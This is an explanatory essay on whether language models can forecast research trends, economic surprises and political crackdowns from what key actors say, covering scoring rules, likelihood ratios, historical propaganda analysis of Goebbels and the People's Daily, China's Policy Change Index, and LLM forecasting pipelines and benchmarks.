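# Forecasting research directions, economic shocks and political crises from what the main actors say: what language models can do

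## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasting means putting a probability on an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Economists, intelligence analysts and bettors on prediction markets (exchanges where people trade on the outcome of events) have long done it with judgement and statistics. Since about 2022 researchers have also tried language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can read far more text than a person can, and much of that text comes from the people who shape events, including scientists' papers, the minutes of central banks, executives' calls with investors and presidents' speeches. Can a model use such texts to predict what will happen next, and are its forecasts better than the ones people already have?

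*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests one kind of forecast, the direction of research. Language models were given the earlier papers on a machine-learning topic, such as medical imaging, and asked to name five ideas that the field would take up. Their forecasts were then checked against the papers of roughly the next three months to count how many of the five had come true.

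In the economy the target is usually a number. Before the US government published its first figure for growth in the third quarter of 2026, the economists in a Reuters poll expected an annual rate of 3.2%, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US economic growth accelerates in third quarter*. Would growth fall short of that? (It did not: the figure was 3.4%.)

In politics, the question may be whether a government will crack down on its opponents. In spring 2026, the authorities in Chad arrested eight opposition leaders who had called a protest march for 2 May. On 8 May they received eight-year prison sentences, as Remadji Hoinathy of the Institute for Security Studies reports in allAfrica's *Chad* (2026). Someone who had read the president's speeches in March might or might not have predicted this.

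### Whose words count

A principal actor is a person or body whose decisions make or largely shape the event. In Chad, that means the president and the people who run the police and the courts. In research, it means the groups that write the papers, so current papers are the evidence and later papers are the outcome. Economic growth fits the definition less well because nobody decides it. A rate-setting committee chooses an interest rate and executives choose how much to invest, but gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) reflects the choices of millions of people who publish nothing. Even a perfect reading of the committee's words would miss most of those choices.

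An actor's communications are the texts the actor wrote, spoke or approved: papers, minutes, policy statements, speeches, and transcripts of press conferences and investor calls. In *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, Ebner and Whitehouse (2026) look for signs of coming violence in the language of authoritarian leaders' speeches, writings and posts.

News about an actor is a different input from the actor's own words, though one article often contains both. New Vision's *President Museveni warns opposition against impunity* (2026) quotes Uganda's president, in an address to the nation, on why arrested opposition leaders get no bail: "because they threaten the safety of witnesses". The quoted words are his, but the newspaper wrote the headline and chose which sentences to print, and a transcript of the whole address might leave another impression. Other reports describe what an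 actor did and hardly quote the actor. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026) describes how police and soldiers detained, beat and threatened opposition members, lawyers and journalists around the August election. A model that predicts more arrests from this report is extrapolating from conduct. The forecast may be sound, but it is not evidence that leaders' language reveals what they will do.

A share price or a betting price already contains many people's forecasts, and so does a poll of economists. An external forecast is any forecast that a market, a crowd, experts or a statistical model has already supplied.

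Many studies mix these inputs. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents (language models that can use tools, here web search) on sixteen US economic indicators. The agents chose their own searches and could read material including official statistics, market signals, central-bank communications and news. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the agents had simply copied the published forecasts. But when an agent does well, we still cannot tell from its score how much the central bankers' words contributed.

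### From a vague target to a question that someone can settle

A forecasting question has a deadline and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for the users of a large forecasting platform, recommend defining every term, naming an authoritative source and giving an explicit date. They also recommend checking that a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had been met, a test they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because states now fight without declaring war. A question about American decline also fails, and the remedy is to ask several narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

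A "research direction" needs a matching rule, because no later paper will repeat a forecast word for word. In the test by Li and colleagues, a similarity search picks ten candidate papers for each idea, and a separate language model judges them. It scores each paper from 0 to 3 on whether it treats the same problem (P), whether it uses the same method (M) and how specifically it carries out the core of the idea (S). A match requires P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2. One forecast was of an automated search for "jailbreaks", conversations that lead a model to break its safety rules, with a planner choosing the tactics. Two papers on that problem both scored 3 for problem and 2 for method. The paper whose system chose among seven ready-made attacks scored 2 for specificity and counted as a match. The other paper's system discovered its own strategies, so the judge gave it 1 for specificity and it fell short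 of a match. A different judge could reasonably have ruled otherwise. A loosely worded idea can also match many papers while predicting very little.

A "shock" is a deviation from what people expected, so a question about one must specify both the expectation and the outcome. Zhao and colleagues define the surprise in an economic release as the published value minus the consensus of professional forecasters, divided by a historical scale for that indicator so that different indicators can be compared. In the growth case, the published value was 3.4% and the consensus was 3.2%, so the surprise before scaling was 0.2 percentage points. The question must also specify which release counts. The 3.4% comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 29 October. Four weeks later, the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits,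 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the same quarter at 4.3%, above the highest forecast in the Reuters poll, 4.2%. The answer to "Did growth exceed 4%?" therefore changed from no to yes between the two releases.

A bad number is not a shock if economists expected it. On the day of that revision, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported an estimate of 2.9% growth for the quarter then under way. If economists expect 2.9% and the official figure matches, growth will have slowed a good deal without any shock.

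A "crisis" needs a threshold and a date. According to Human Rights Watch's *Chad*, a presidential pardon freed the eight men in August, so a question about whether they were in prison would have resolved yes at the end of May and no at the end of August. Thresholds vary widely. Ebner and Whitehouse borrow a definition of mass killing that requires state agents to cause the intentional deaths of at least 1,000 noncombatants from a discrete group during a period of sustained violence. The prison sentences in Chad and the beatings in Zambia fall far below this. By contrast, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value, which would take only one more protest after a month with ten.

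Even a precise rule can miss the event that people care about. The online essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rule required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. None came, so the question resolved as "no" and anyone who had predicted the launch lost.

With these points settled, the three opening cases might become:

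| Vague target | A question with a rule and a date |
|---|---|
| Where is research on jailbreaks heading? | Will any paper that first appears in the next three months match this stated idea, with P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2? |
| Will the US economy disappoint? | Will the advance estimate of growth for the fourth quarter of 2026 be at least 0.5 points below the median of the last Reuters poll before the release? |
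| Will Chad's government turn on its opponents again? | Before 30 June 2027, will a court in Chad sentence three or more leaders of opposition parties to at least a year in prison, according to Human Rights Watch? |

### What the model knows, and when

Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous collection of text. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, and further training enables it to answer questions. The developers then leave the model unchanged. Its knowledge cutoff is the date when the training data is supposed to end.

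*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's stated cutoff as only a guideline. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and denied knowledge of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have guessed, since the press had discussed such a meeting in October.

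A model gets newer text through search. Software runs a query and places the pages it finds in the model's input, along with the question. The model reads them as it would any text a user pasted in, and what it learned in training doesn't change.

Researchers then make the forecast in one of two ways. In a direct forecast, the language model outputs a probability or a value. In the other method, the language model or simpler software converts documents into a text index, which is a numerical measure such as a hostility score for each speech, and a statistical model uses the index to make the forecast. The two methods can fail for different reasons. A direct forecast may come entirely from what the model learned in training, and not from the speech. An index is easier to inspect, but it leaves out anything its designers did not think to measure.

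### Base rates, scores and tests

The base rate is how often a type of event has happened in comparable cases. If one government in twenty jails an opposition leader in a given year, a forecaster should start at 5% before reading any new statement, and adjust that estimate for a menacing speech only as far as the evidence justifies.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Of the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between the candidates. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast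 is less well calibrated but much more informative.

The usual measure of error is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the score over many questions because a single miss may be bad luck. If a forecaster says 70% ten times and seven of the events happen, the average is 0.21. If only five happen, the average is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Exaggeration also worsens the score. When seven of the ten events happen, a forecaster who said 90% each time averages 0.25 instead of 0.21.

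Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. An average of 0.20 on close elections may therefore reflect a good deal more insight than an average of 0.05 on coups, which a forecaster may be able to get from the base rate alone.

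Researchers can collect such scores in two ways. A hindcast is a forecast of an event that has already happened, made with only earlier information supplied; computer scientists also call this backtesting or retrodiction. It gives results at once but is open to leakage, where information from after the forecast date somehow reaches the forecaster. In a prospective test, researchers record the forecasts before the outcomes exist. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench this way, and put the same questions to models, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Researchers must then wait for the outcomes, which takes ten years for some of the questions.

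Ebner and Whitehouse's retrospective pilot study covers 700,000 words from twenty historical leaders. Some were responsible for mass violence, and the others, included for comparison, were authoritarians who used little or none. Half of the ten people who checked the coding scheme did not know the hypotheses, which gives some protection against confirmation bias. But the researchers picked leaders whose records they already knew, so the study cannot show how often leaders who talk like this go on to commit mass violence.

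A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure is released. For example, the third quarter ended on 30 September, but its first official growth figure came out on 29 October. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, estimates growth in the meantime with a model called GDPNow, which adds up statistical forecasts of 13 components of GDP. Most of what a nowcast estimates has already happened, and much of the underlying data is public, so success at nowcasting is poor evidence that a forecaster can predict a recession a year ahead.

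### Three claims to keep apart

Work on this subject often runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the model reads the text well. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025) tests this with essays by 871 people, who wrote for six to eight minutes about their country, religion or university. They also filled in a questionnaire on "identity fusion", the feeling that oneself and the group are one. The task is to recover the questionnaire score from the essay. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction, although it involves no future events.

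Another claim is that the text predicts the event. Ebner and Whitehouse make this kind of claim when they argue that a leader who speaks of his people as kin and of some other group as a mortal threat is more likely to turn to mass violence. They also hold that explicit threats alone are not enough to predict violence. Even a flawless reader could not forecast what leaders would do from their language if the two had no connection.

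The last is that the forecast adds to what was already available. In the week of the October growth figure, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, told reporters that "economic activity is expanding at a strong pace", as Mutikani reports. A model that took this as a sign of healthy growth would have interpreted him correctly and been right about growth, but the economists in the poll already expected 3.2%. Unless his words brought the model's estimate closer to 3.4% than theirs, they were of no use to anyone who had seen the poll. Zhao and colleagues make this comparison in one of their scores, where 0 means no better than the professional consensus. A forecast's added value is how much combining it with the consensus reduces the error of the consensus alone. Even a model that scores below 0 may add value in this sense, if its errors fall on different occasions from the economists'.

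## Why an actor's words can reveal what comes next, and when they mislead

An actor's words help a forecaster if the actor speaks differently when it is about to act. Its language may change for several reasons, each of which stops applying in different circumstances.

### From words to events

In the simplest case, an actor states an intention and carries it out, as when a finance minister says that a tax will rise in April and it does. But even a sincere statement can turn out wrong. For example, a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. If a president promises to arrest anyone who marches on Saturday and the organisers call off the march, the police arrest nobody, even though he meant what he said.

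Speakers also reveal more than they intend. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, reports that after the Second World War, US Army instructors taught that monitors should listen to foreign radio continuously, because even mundane broadcasts could contain intelligence the enemy had let slip. If a station kept mentioning a city, the enemy's commanders evidently thought it important and might attack it. Likewise, growing disagreement in a rate-setting committee's minutes may come before a change that no member has announced.

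Some governments need the public's cooperation, so they have to prepare people for a new policy. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) gives an example from the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. In February 1977, five months after Mao Zedong's death, the paper published a pledge to uphold whatever decisions he had made. In May 1978 it published an article titled "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which implied that Mao's instructions were no longer decisive. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began late that year. The editors had little freedom in such matters. Mao had once removed an editor-in-chief who chose not to promote some of his speeches.

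Finally, a statement can help cause the event. Chan and Zhong cite research by David Yanagizawa-Drott, who found that radio propaganda increased participation in the killings in Rwanda in 1994. A forecaster using such broadcasts has to estimate how many people will listen and obey, as well as what the broadcasters want.

Actors can mislead forecasters by making threats they won't carry out or denying plans they have. Silence is as much of a problem. Mao began the Cultural Revolution in 1966 as a covert operation against his opponents, and the *People's Daily* did not promote it in advance. The hardest obstacle is that actors often don't know what they will do. In 2008 the Chinese government adopted a four-trillion-yuan stimulus package in response to the global financial crisis. A year earlier it had no such plan to reveal. Forecasting the stimulus in 2007 would have required forecasting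 the crisis, and Chinese leaders' words were a poor guide to that.

### What a statement is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change a forecast. It is the probability of hearing the statement when the event is coming, divided by the probability of hearing it when the event is not coming. It multiplies the odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

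Suppose that governments in a certain kind of dispute use force in 10% of cases, or odds of 1 to 9. One government is three times as likely to threaten force in disputes where it later uses it as in disputes where it doesn't. After it makes a threat, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Another government threatens force in nearly every dispute, and is only 1.2 times as likely to do so when it later uses force as when it doesn't. Its threat raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%, which hardly changes the forecast.

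Counting cases makes the arithmetic easier to see. In the table, each government has 1,000 disputes and uses force in 100 of them.

| | Threats in the 100 disputes that end in force | Threats in the other 900 | Chance of force after a threat | Chance of force without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective government (ratio 3) | 60 | 180 | 25% | 5% |
| Government that threatens routinely (ratio 1.2) | 96 | 720 | 12% | 2% |

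Even the selective government carries out only one in four of its threats. The last column shows that when the government that always threatens says nothing, the probability falls from 10% to 2%, so its silence is more informative than its threats. This holds only while the government has no reason to hide its plans. A government preparing a surprise attack may go quiet on purpose, and then silence should raise the forecast.

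Two independent threats, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability from 10% to 50%. But threats are rarely independent. If a minister repeats the president's line the next morning, he would probably have done so whether or not the government meant it, so the second ratio is close to 1. A forecaster who feeds twenty articles about one speech into a model and treats each as new evidence will be far too confident.

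To estimate a ratio, a researcher needs cases in which nothing happened as well as cases in which something did. A collection of speeches that came before wars, even if all of them contain threats, supplies only the numerator. The ratio is also specific to the speaker, audience and period.

### How Allied analysts read Goebbels

The United States began to monitor foreign broadcasts systematically in 1941, through a service within the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates American radio. The CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis* relates that the staff included Hans Speier, an émigré who had been studying German war propaganda in New York. Harold Graves, who helped organise the service, later recalled that he had no idea how to begin until someone told him that scientific analysts should classify and count. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*,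 the analysts did so at first, but soon began to recognise patterns and draw inferences without counting.

After the war, Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, checked the FCC's inferences about Nazi strategy against historical evidence. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) describes this work and how he tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the successful inferences. His 1959 book has twenty case studies, including ones on whether Germany would attack in Russia in 1943 and where it expected the Allies to land in 1942. Few forecasters have been able to check their inferences against their opponents' files, but George could use German war documents and official records, as the CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, explains.

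George could score only the inferences he could check against the files, so his accuracy rate leaves out any that were too vague or that concerned matters the Germans did not write down. He concluded cautiously that propaganda analysis could serve as a diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference, and that its techniques could be improved.

George reconstructed a way of reasoning from the text back to its causes. An analyst notices a change in what the propagandist tells a particular audience and asks what the propagandist is trying to achieve with it. The analyst then asks what the leaders must believe, expect or intend for that aim to make sense, and what situation would lead them to believe it. At each step the analyst also has to consider other explanations for the same words. One change of phrasing may be enough for this kind of inference, so frequency matters less than it does in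 a count of hostile terms. George nevertheless criticised the FCC for making too little use of counting. His reviewer thought the real question was how best to combine the two approaches for each intelligence problem.

The best-known example of such reasoning comes from British analysts. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, was promising the German people that Germany would use a new weapon to avenge the bombing of their cities. The analysts assumed that he would not deliberately mislead his own public about an increase in German power, because disappointed listeners would stop believing him. They concluded that Germany did have some sort of new weapon. To estimate the date, they reasoned from the same assumption that he would not promise revenge too long before he could deliver it, and they took three months as the longest he would allow himself.

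In a wartime poll reported in TIME's *World Battlefronts One Fell Stroke*, 59% of respondents in Britain drew the opposite conclusion from the same threats and thought the Nazis were bluffing about their secret weapons. This was a reasonable judgement of threats against an enemy, since Goebbels lost little if he frightened the British for nothing. The analysts relied instead on his promises to Germans, which he would have to answer for. The two kinds of statement therefore had different likelihood ratios, although they concerned the same weapon.

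The weapon existed, but the predicted date was too early. The first V-1 flying bombs fell on London a week after the Normandy landings of June 1944, according to an archive's introduction to Goebbels's *The Question of Revenge* (1944). Three months from any promise made in 1943 would have ended by the end of March 1944. The reasoning could at best show when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready, and they could be wrong.

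An intelligence report reproduced in *German History in Documents and Images* shows that the British already knew of the German long-range weapons by the middle of 1943. Agents had reported on them, and hidden microphones had picked up German prisoners talking about them. The analysis therefore confirmed other evidence that a weapon existed, and any new information it provided was mainly about the timing.

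The FCC's analysts did worse than the British on the V-weapons. They also failed to work out what the Germans expected in North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. Nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about North Africa, so they kept searching the broadcasts for German views on a landing across the Channel or elsewhere in northern Europe. They failed because they were asking about the wrong place, not because of deception, and a language model given the wrong forecasting question would fail in the same way.

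Propaganda analysis had a notable success in Korea. At the start of November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had entered the country, other American intelligence offices put their number at 18,000 "volunteers". The broadcast analysts, who by then worked for the CIA, inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that there were at least 100,000, which Terrazas calls fairly accurate. This was like a nowcast, because the troops had already arrived. The CIA also concluded that its analysts' methods would have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with the Yugoslav leader Tito, possibly several weeks ahead, but the people who did that hindcast already knew about the break.

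Terrazas reports that colleagues in the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence wanted the propaganda analysts to report only the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any further conclusions "dangerous" and "hazardous". A RAND study disagreed and recommended keeping the propaganda analysts apart from the political analysts, so that their evidence would be independent. That separation also lets a forecaster see what the speeches alone contributed.

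### An index of surprise

Chan and Zhong automated part of this work. Their Policy Change Index for China is computed from the text of nearly two million *People's Daily* articles published between 1946 and early 2019. It relies on the idea that if the Party has to prepare the public for a new policy, its newspaper should begin to emphasise different subjects before the policy arrives.

Emphasis is hard to measure, so they use the front page as a substitute. For each quarter, they take the articles of the previous five years and train a neural network to tell from an article's text, its length and a few other facts whether it appeared on page one. The network is an older and much smaller kind than today's language models. It trains on 60% of the articles, and the researchers use another 20% to choose its settings. They test it on the remaining 20% and then on the articles of the new quarter.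 If the editors' priorities have stayed the same, the two scores should be similar. The index is the gap between them:

PCI = |F1 in the five-year window − F1 in the new quarter|

F1 combines precision, the share of articles assigned to the front page that really appeared there, and recall, the share of real front-page articles that the network found. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Accuracy would be misleading because only 11.8% of the articles were on the front page, so a program that assigned none of them to it would be right 88% of the time. In an invented example, a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7 give an F1 of 0.75. If they fall to 0.6 and 0.5 in the new quarter, F1 is 0.55 and the index is 0.20.

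The formula takes an absolute value, so a sudden improvement counts as much as a deterioration. Around 1990, reformers and conservatives in the Party leadership disagreed, and articles in favour of reform reached the front page on some days and not on others, so the network could find little pattern. It did much better in the first quarter of 1993, which suggested that one side had prevailed. That November, the government launched a broad programme of market reform. In early 2004 the score fell because the front page carried articles that the network did not expect there, on subjects such as poverty and support for farmers, and market reform then slowed.

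The index doesn't show what the new policy will be. To find out, Chan and Zhong drew samples of misclassified articles and sorted them into topics by hand. They did this decades after the events of 1993, when they knew what had followed, and people who know the outcome are likely to see signs of it in ambiguous articles.

Their record against the main events in China's economic history is mixed:

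| Event | Behaviour of the index |
|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Rose months earlier |
| Cultural Revolution, 1966 | Rose as it began, with no advance warning |
| Start of economic reform, 1978 | Rose months earlier |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform, 1989 | Did not rise |
| Faster reform, November 1993 | Rose in the first quarter of 1993 |
| Slower reform, October 2005 | Rose in the first quarter of 2004 |
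| Stimulus package, 2008 | Gave no advance warning |

If the index works by detecting public preparation, these misses are to be expected. Mao's operation was secret, and the stimulus was a response to an unforeseen shock. The newspaper printed only one article on the Tiananmen killings of 4 June 1989, just over a hundred words long.

Chan and Zhong say that the index has produced no major false alarms. This claim is harder to accept than their list of hits, because they count a success whenever the index spikes before a policy change, without specifying how high the spike must be or how soon the change must follow. By the dates in their paper, the 2004 warning came seven quarters before the slowdown; in a later article, they put the lead at five. Chinese policy rarely goes that long without changing. With no deadline, a spike will eventually precede something that historians consider important,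 so almost nothing can count as a false alarm.

Some information from later years also leaks into the forecasts. The network represents each word by a set of numbers that encodes its meaning, and other researchers derived those numbers from the newspaper's text up to 2017. So when the network "forecasts" 1958, it uses word meanings learned partly from later decades. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this, and the effect may well be small, since a word's meaning contains little information about a coming policy. Past values can also change as the models improve, as Chan and Zhong note in the documentation published with their code, so we can't assume that the 2004 spike on today's chart would have been visible in 2004.

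Forecasts made since the index appeared are better evidence, though there are few. In early 2019 the United States was pressing China to reduce the state's role in its economy. Chan and Zhong saw the newspaper emphasizing state-owned companies more and predicted that China would not concede. The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* reports that the talks collapsed two weeks after the warning, although American policy experts and the *Wall Street Journal* had expected the pressure to work. In 2020 the index showed a new emphasis on military power. A few months later Chinese fighter jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese troops were confronting Indian troops at the border.

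Zhong works at the Mercatus Center, which chose these cases. The trade forecast was specific enough that it could have failed, and it came true. The military forecast was so vague that an incident at sea, in the air or on any of China's land borders would have fulfilled it. The index also doesn't produce probabilities, so we can't calculate its Brier score and compare it with that of a forecaster who expects most policies to continue.

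### Looking for another Tiananmen

In 2019, as protests spread in Hong Kong, Chan and Zhong built a second index to warn of a violent crackdown. They describe the method in *The "Value" of Propaganda*. In the days before the army cleared Tiananmen Square, the *People's Daily* had stopped calling the demonstrators "protesters" and begun calling them "rioters". It had earlier described the students as good-hearted, but now accused them of wanting to ruin the country's future. Chan and Zhong reasoned that if the Party meant to use force in Hong Kong, it would change its language in the same way.

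They trained a model on the newspaper's articles about the 1989 protests to estimate an article's date from its text. Then they gave it articles about Hong Kong. Because the model was trained only on coverage from 1989, it assigned each article a date in that year, and this mistaken date is the index. The closer the index is to 4 June 1989, the more the Hong Kong coverage resembles the coverage just before the killings.

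On 5 August 2019, when the Chinese authorities held an anti-riot drill near the Hong Kong border, the index reached 26 May, nine days before the crackdown. By 14 October, after China and the United States had agreed to sign a limited trade deal, it had fallen back to 8 May. By 17 October, after the US House of Representatives had passed a bill supporting Hong Kong's protesters, it had risen to 16 May. It rose again during the violence in November.

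The army never cleared the streets. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, and the authorities used it to arrest leading members of the opposition. The index had been built to recognise a different form of repression. It is impossible to say whether the August reading was a false alarm, because Chan and Zhong had set no threshold for predicting a crackdown.

A more basic weakness is that there is too little data to estimate the likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of such language before a crackdown with its chance during protests that end without one. There is only one example of a crackdown, and the training data contained no protests that ended without one. The *People's Daily* may call protesters rioters whenever a protest turns violent, in which case the ratio would be close to 1 and a reading of 26 May would be evidence of conditions on the streets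 but reveal very little about the government's plans. The swings in October also suggest that the language was responding to relations with Washington.

### When the speaker knows who is reading

These methods all rely on habits that a speaker could change. George discussed the possibility that an enemy might skip its usual propaganda before a major operation to avoid giving warning. However, a speaker who stays silent loses the benefits of the propaganda. Goebbels could have kept quiet about the V-weapons, but he was publicly promising revenge to keep up the morale of Germans under bombardment.

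The same trade-off applies to the *People's Daily*. The code for the Policy Change Index is public and the Party has the newspaper's text, so Chinese officials could run the index and adjust the front page until the index stayed flat. But officials throughout the country also read the front page to learn what their leaders want, so changes that misled foreign analysts would mislead them too. Chan and Zhong decline to guess how long the index will keep its predictive power. That power seems likely to last longest for policies that need many people's cooperation, and to be weakest for a purge or an attack.

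Companies can adapt more easily. American listed companies file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors' programs download them and score their tone. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which many of these programs adopted. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023) used automated downloads to estimate how many machines read each company's reports. After the list appeared, companies with many machine readers used its words less, relative to companies with few. They did not similarly cut back on words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative. If the cause had been better business, both kinds of word should have become rarer.

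A company risks very little by swapping a word for a milder synonym, as long as the facts remain accurate, but the swap weakens any forecast that depends on counting the original word. A likelihood ratio estimated from reports written before 2011 may therefore be wrong for later reports. Synonyms have less effect on programs that consider context, but managers can test their drafts on those programs too. Cao and his colleagues found a similar adjustment after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that investors could use to judge the tone of whole sentences.

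## Turning statements into a forecast, step by step

Many forecasting systems build on one that Danny Halawi and three co-authors described in 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains its steps. A language model writes search queries about the question, and software runs them on news from before the question date. The system ranks the articles by relevance, and the model reads the top ones and gives a probability. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system did about as well as a crowd of human forecasters by combining the answers of several models. Later systems often let the model choose each search after reading the results of the previous one, and some also correct the final probability.

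An invented example can show the whole procedure. The government of Varenia subsidises petrol to keep it cheap, and the cost of the subsidy is rising. The question to forecast is whether the government will raise the petrol price.

### The question and the texts

On 1 March 2027 the forecaster asks whether the Varenian government will raise the official petrol price by at least 10% by 30 June, according to its official gazette. Governments with similar subsidies did this in 24 of 120 earlier four-month periods, so the base rate is 20%. The question needs a deadline so that it can be answered "no". Pratt and colleagues point out that without a deadline, a prediction that AI will reach human level can never be proved wrong, since it may always come true later.

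The forecaster gathers 400 documents, including the president's speeches, finance ministry statements and news reports, and drops 60 that have no reliable date. The date on a web page isn't always enough, because newspapers rewrite articles after publishing them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an archive that saves copies of news pages every month. A wrong date matters more in a hindcast, where it can let in an article that reveals the outcome, than in a live forecast, where it may only make an old threat look new.

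Most of the other 340 documents have nothing to do with petrol. Chandak and colleagues split articles into passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the model the passages closest in meaning to the question. Accuracy stopped improving after about five passages. For Varenia, the software picks twelve passages. Seven report the same speech by the finance minister, so the forecaster replaces those seven with one transcript, leaving six separate statements. A model can also shorten the texts. In one test in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a model cut search results to about a tenth of their length, and the forecasts were no less accurate.

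### From words to a probability

To build a text index, a language model scores each finance ministry statement from 0 to 10 for how strongly it presents the subsidy as unaffordable. The monthly average has risen from 3 to 6. The forecaster scores the texts from the 120 earlier periods in the same way and fits a statistical model to them. Suppose the result is

log odds = −2.6 + 0.4 × index

where the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An index of 3 gives −1.4, which is a probability of 20%, and an index of 6 gives −0.2, or 45%. Anyone can check this calculation, but with only 24 price rises in the data the figure of 0.4 is a rough estimate.

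*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses a property valuation to show what such models miss. A statistical model can compare a building with similar ones nearby, but it can't take account of a news report that the building next door has begun to tilt. In Varenia, the equivalent might be a report that the finance minister has asked the army to guard petrol stations next month, which would not affect the index.

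In a direct forecast, the model could use that report. Given the question, the base rate and the six statements, it produces a forecast of 35%. You can't tell from that number alone whether the statements mattered, but the forecaster can find out by running the model again without them. If the second forecast is 22%, the statements added 13 points.

A third method is to simulate the actor. The forecaster gives the model a profile of Varenia's president, some of his speeches and a list of options, and asks it to choose as he would. The model chooses to raise the price in 26 of 40 runs, or 65%. That 65% is how often one model makes this choice under one set of instructions, and it may be far from the probability that the president will raise the price. If the profile leaves out the riots that followed the last price rise, all 40 runs lack that information.

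A related problem appeared in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), which gave models profiles of the Parliament's members and asked the models to predict how each member would vote. The models leaned towards the centre-left. The profiles had more effect when the models answered in their own words before picking an option. Parliamentary votes are a good test because there are many of them, so researchers can average over the results, which they can't do with a president's one-off decision.

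A simulation that chooses from a list of options also can't predict a move that the researchers didn't think of. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), for example, one model acts for five governments, and in every round it picks an economic, a security and a diplomatic action for each from a list. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests separately whether simulated people's answers vary as much as real people's and whether a change in the situation moves both in the same direction. The second test matters more to a forecaster who wants to know how a president will react to an oil shock.

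| | Text index | Direct forecast | Simulated actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Dozens of comparable past cases, with texts from each | The question and some recent texts | A detailed profile and a list of options |
| What it hides | Anything the index does not measure | Whether the answer came from the texts or from training | The model's own leanings |
| When it suits | Decisions that recur, such as interest rates and budgets | One-off events | Exploring how an actor might respond to something new |

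Most of the experiments below concern direct forecasts, which are the easiest to run on hundreds of unrelated questions.

### How little the instructions matter

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, including any instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024 answered 100 questions under 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a probability, and the other 37 added advice, such as to think step by step, argue both sides or start from the base rate. In the main analysis, none of these additions reliably improved on the simple request. Telling the model to start from the base rate lowered the Brier score by about 0.011, from an average of just over 0.2, but this improvement was statistically significant only in a simpler and less robust analysis.

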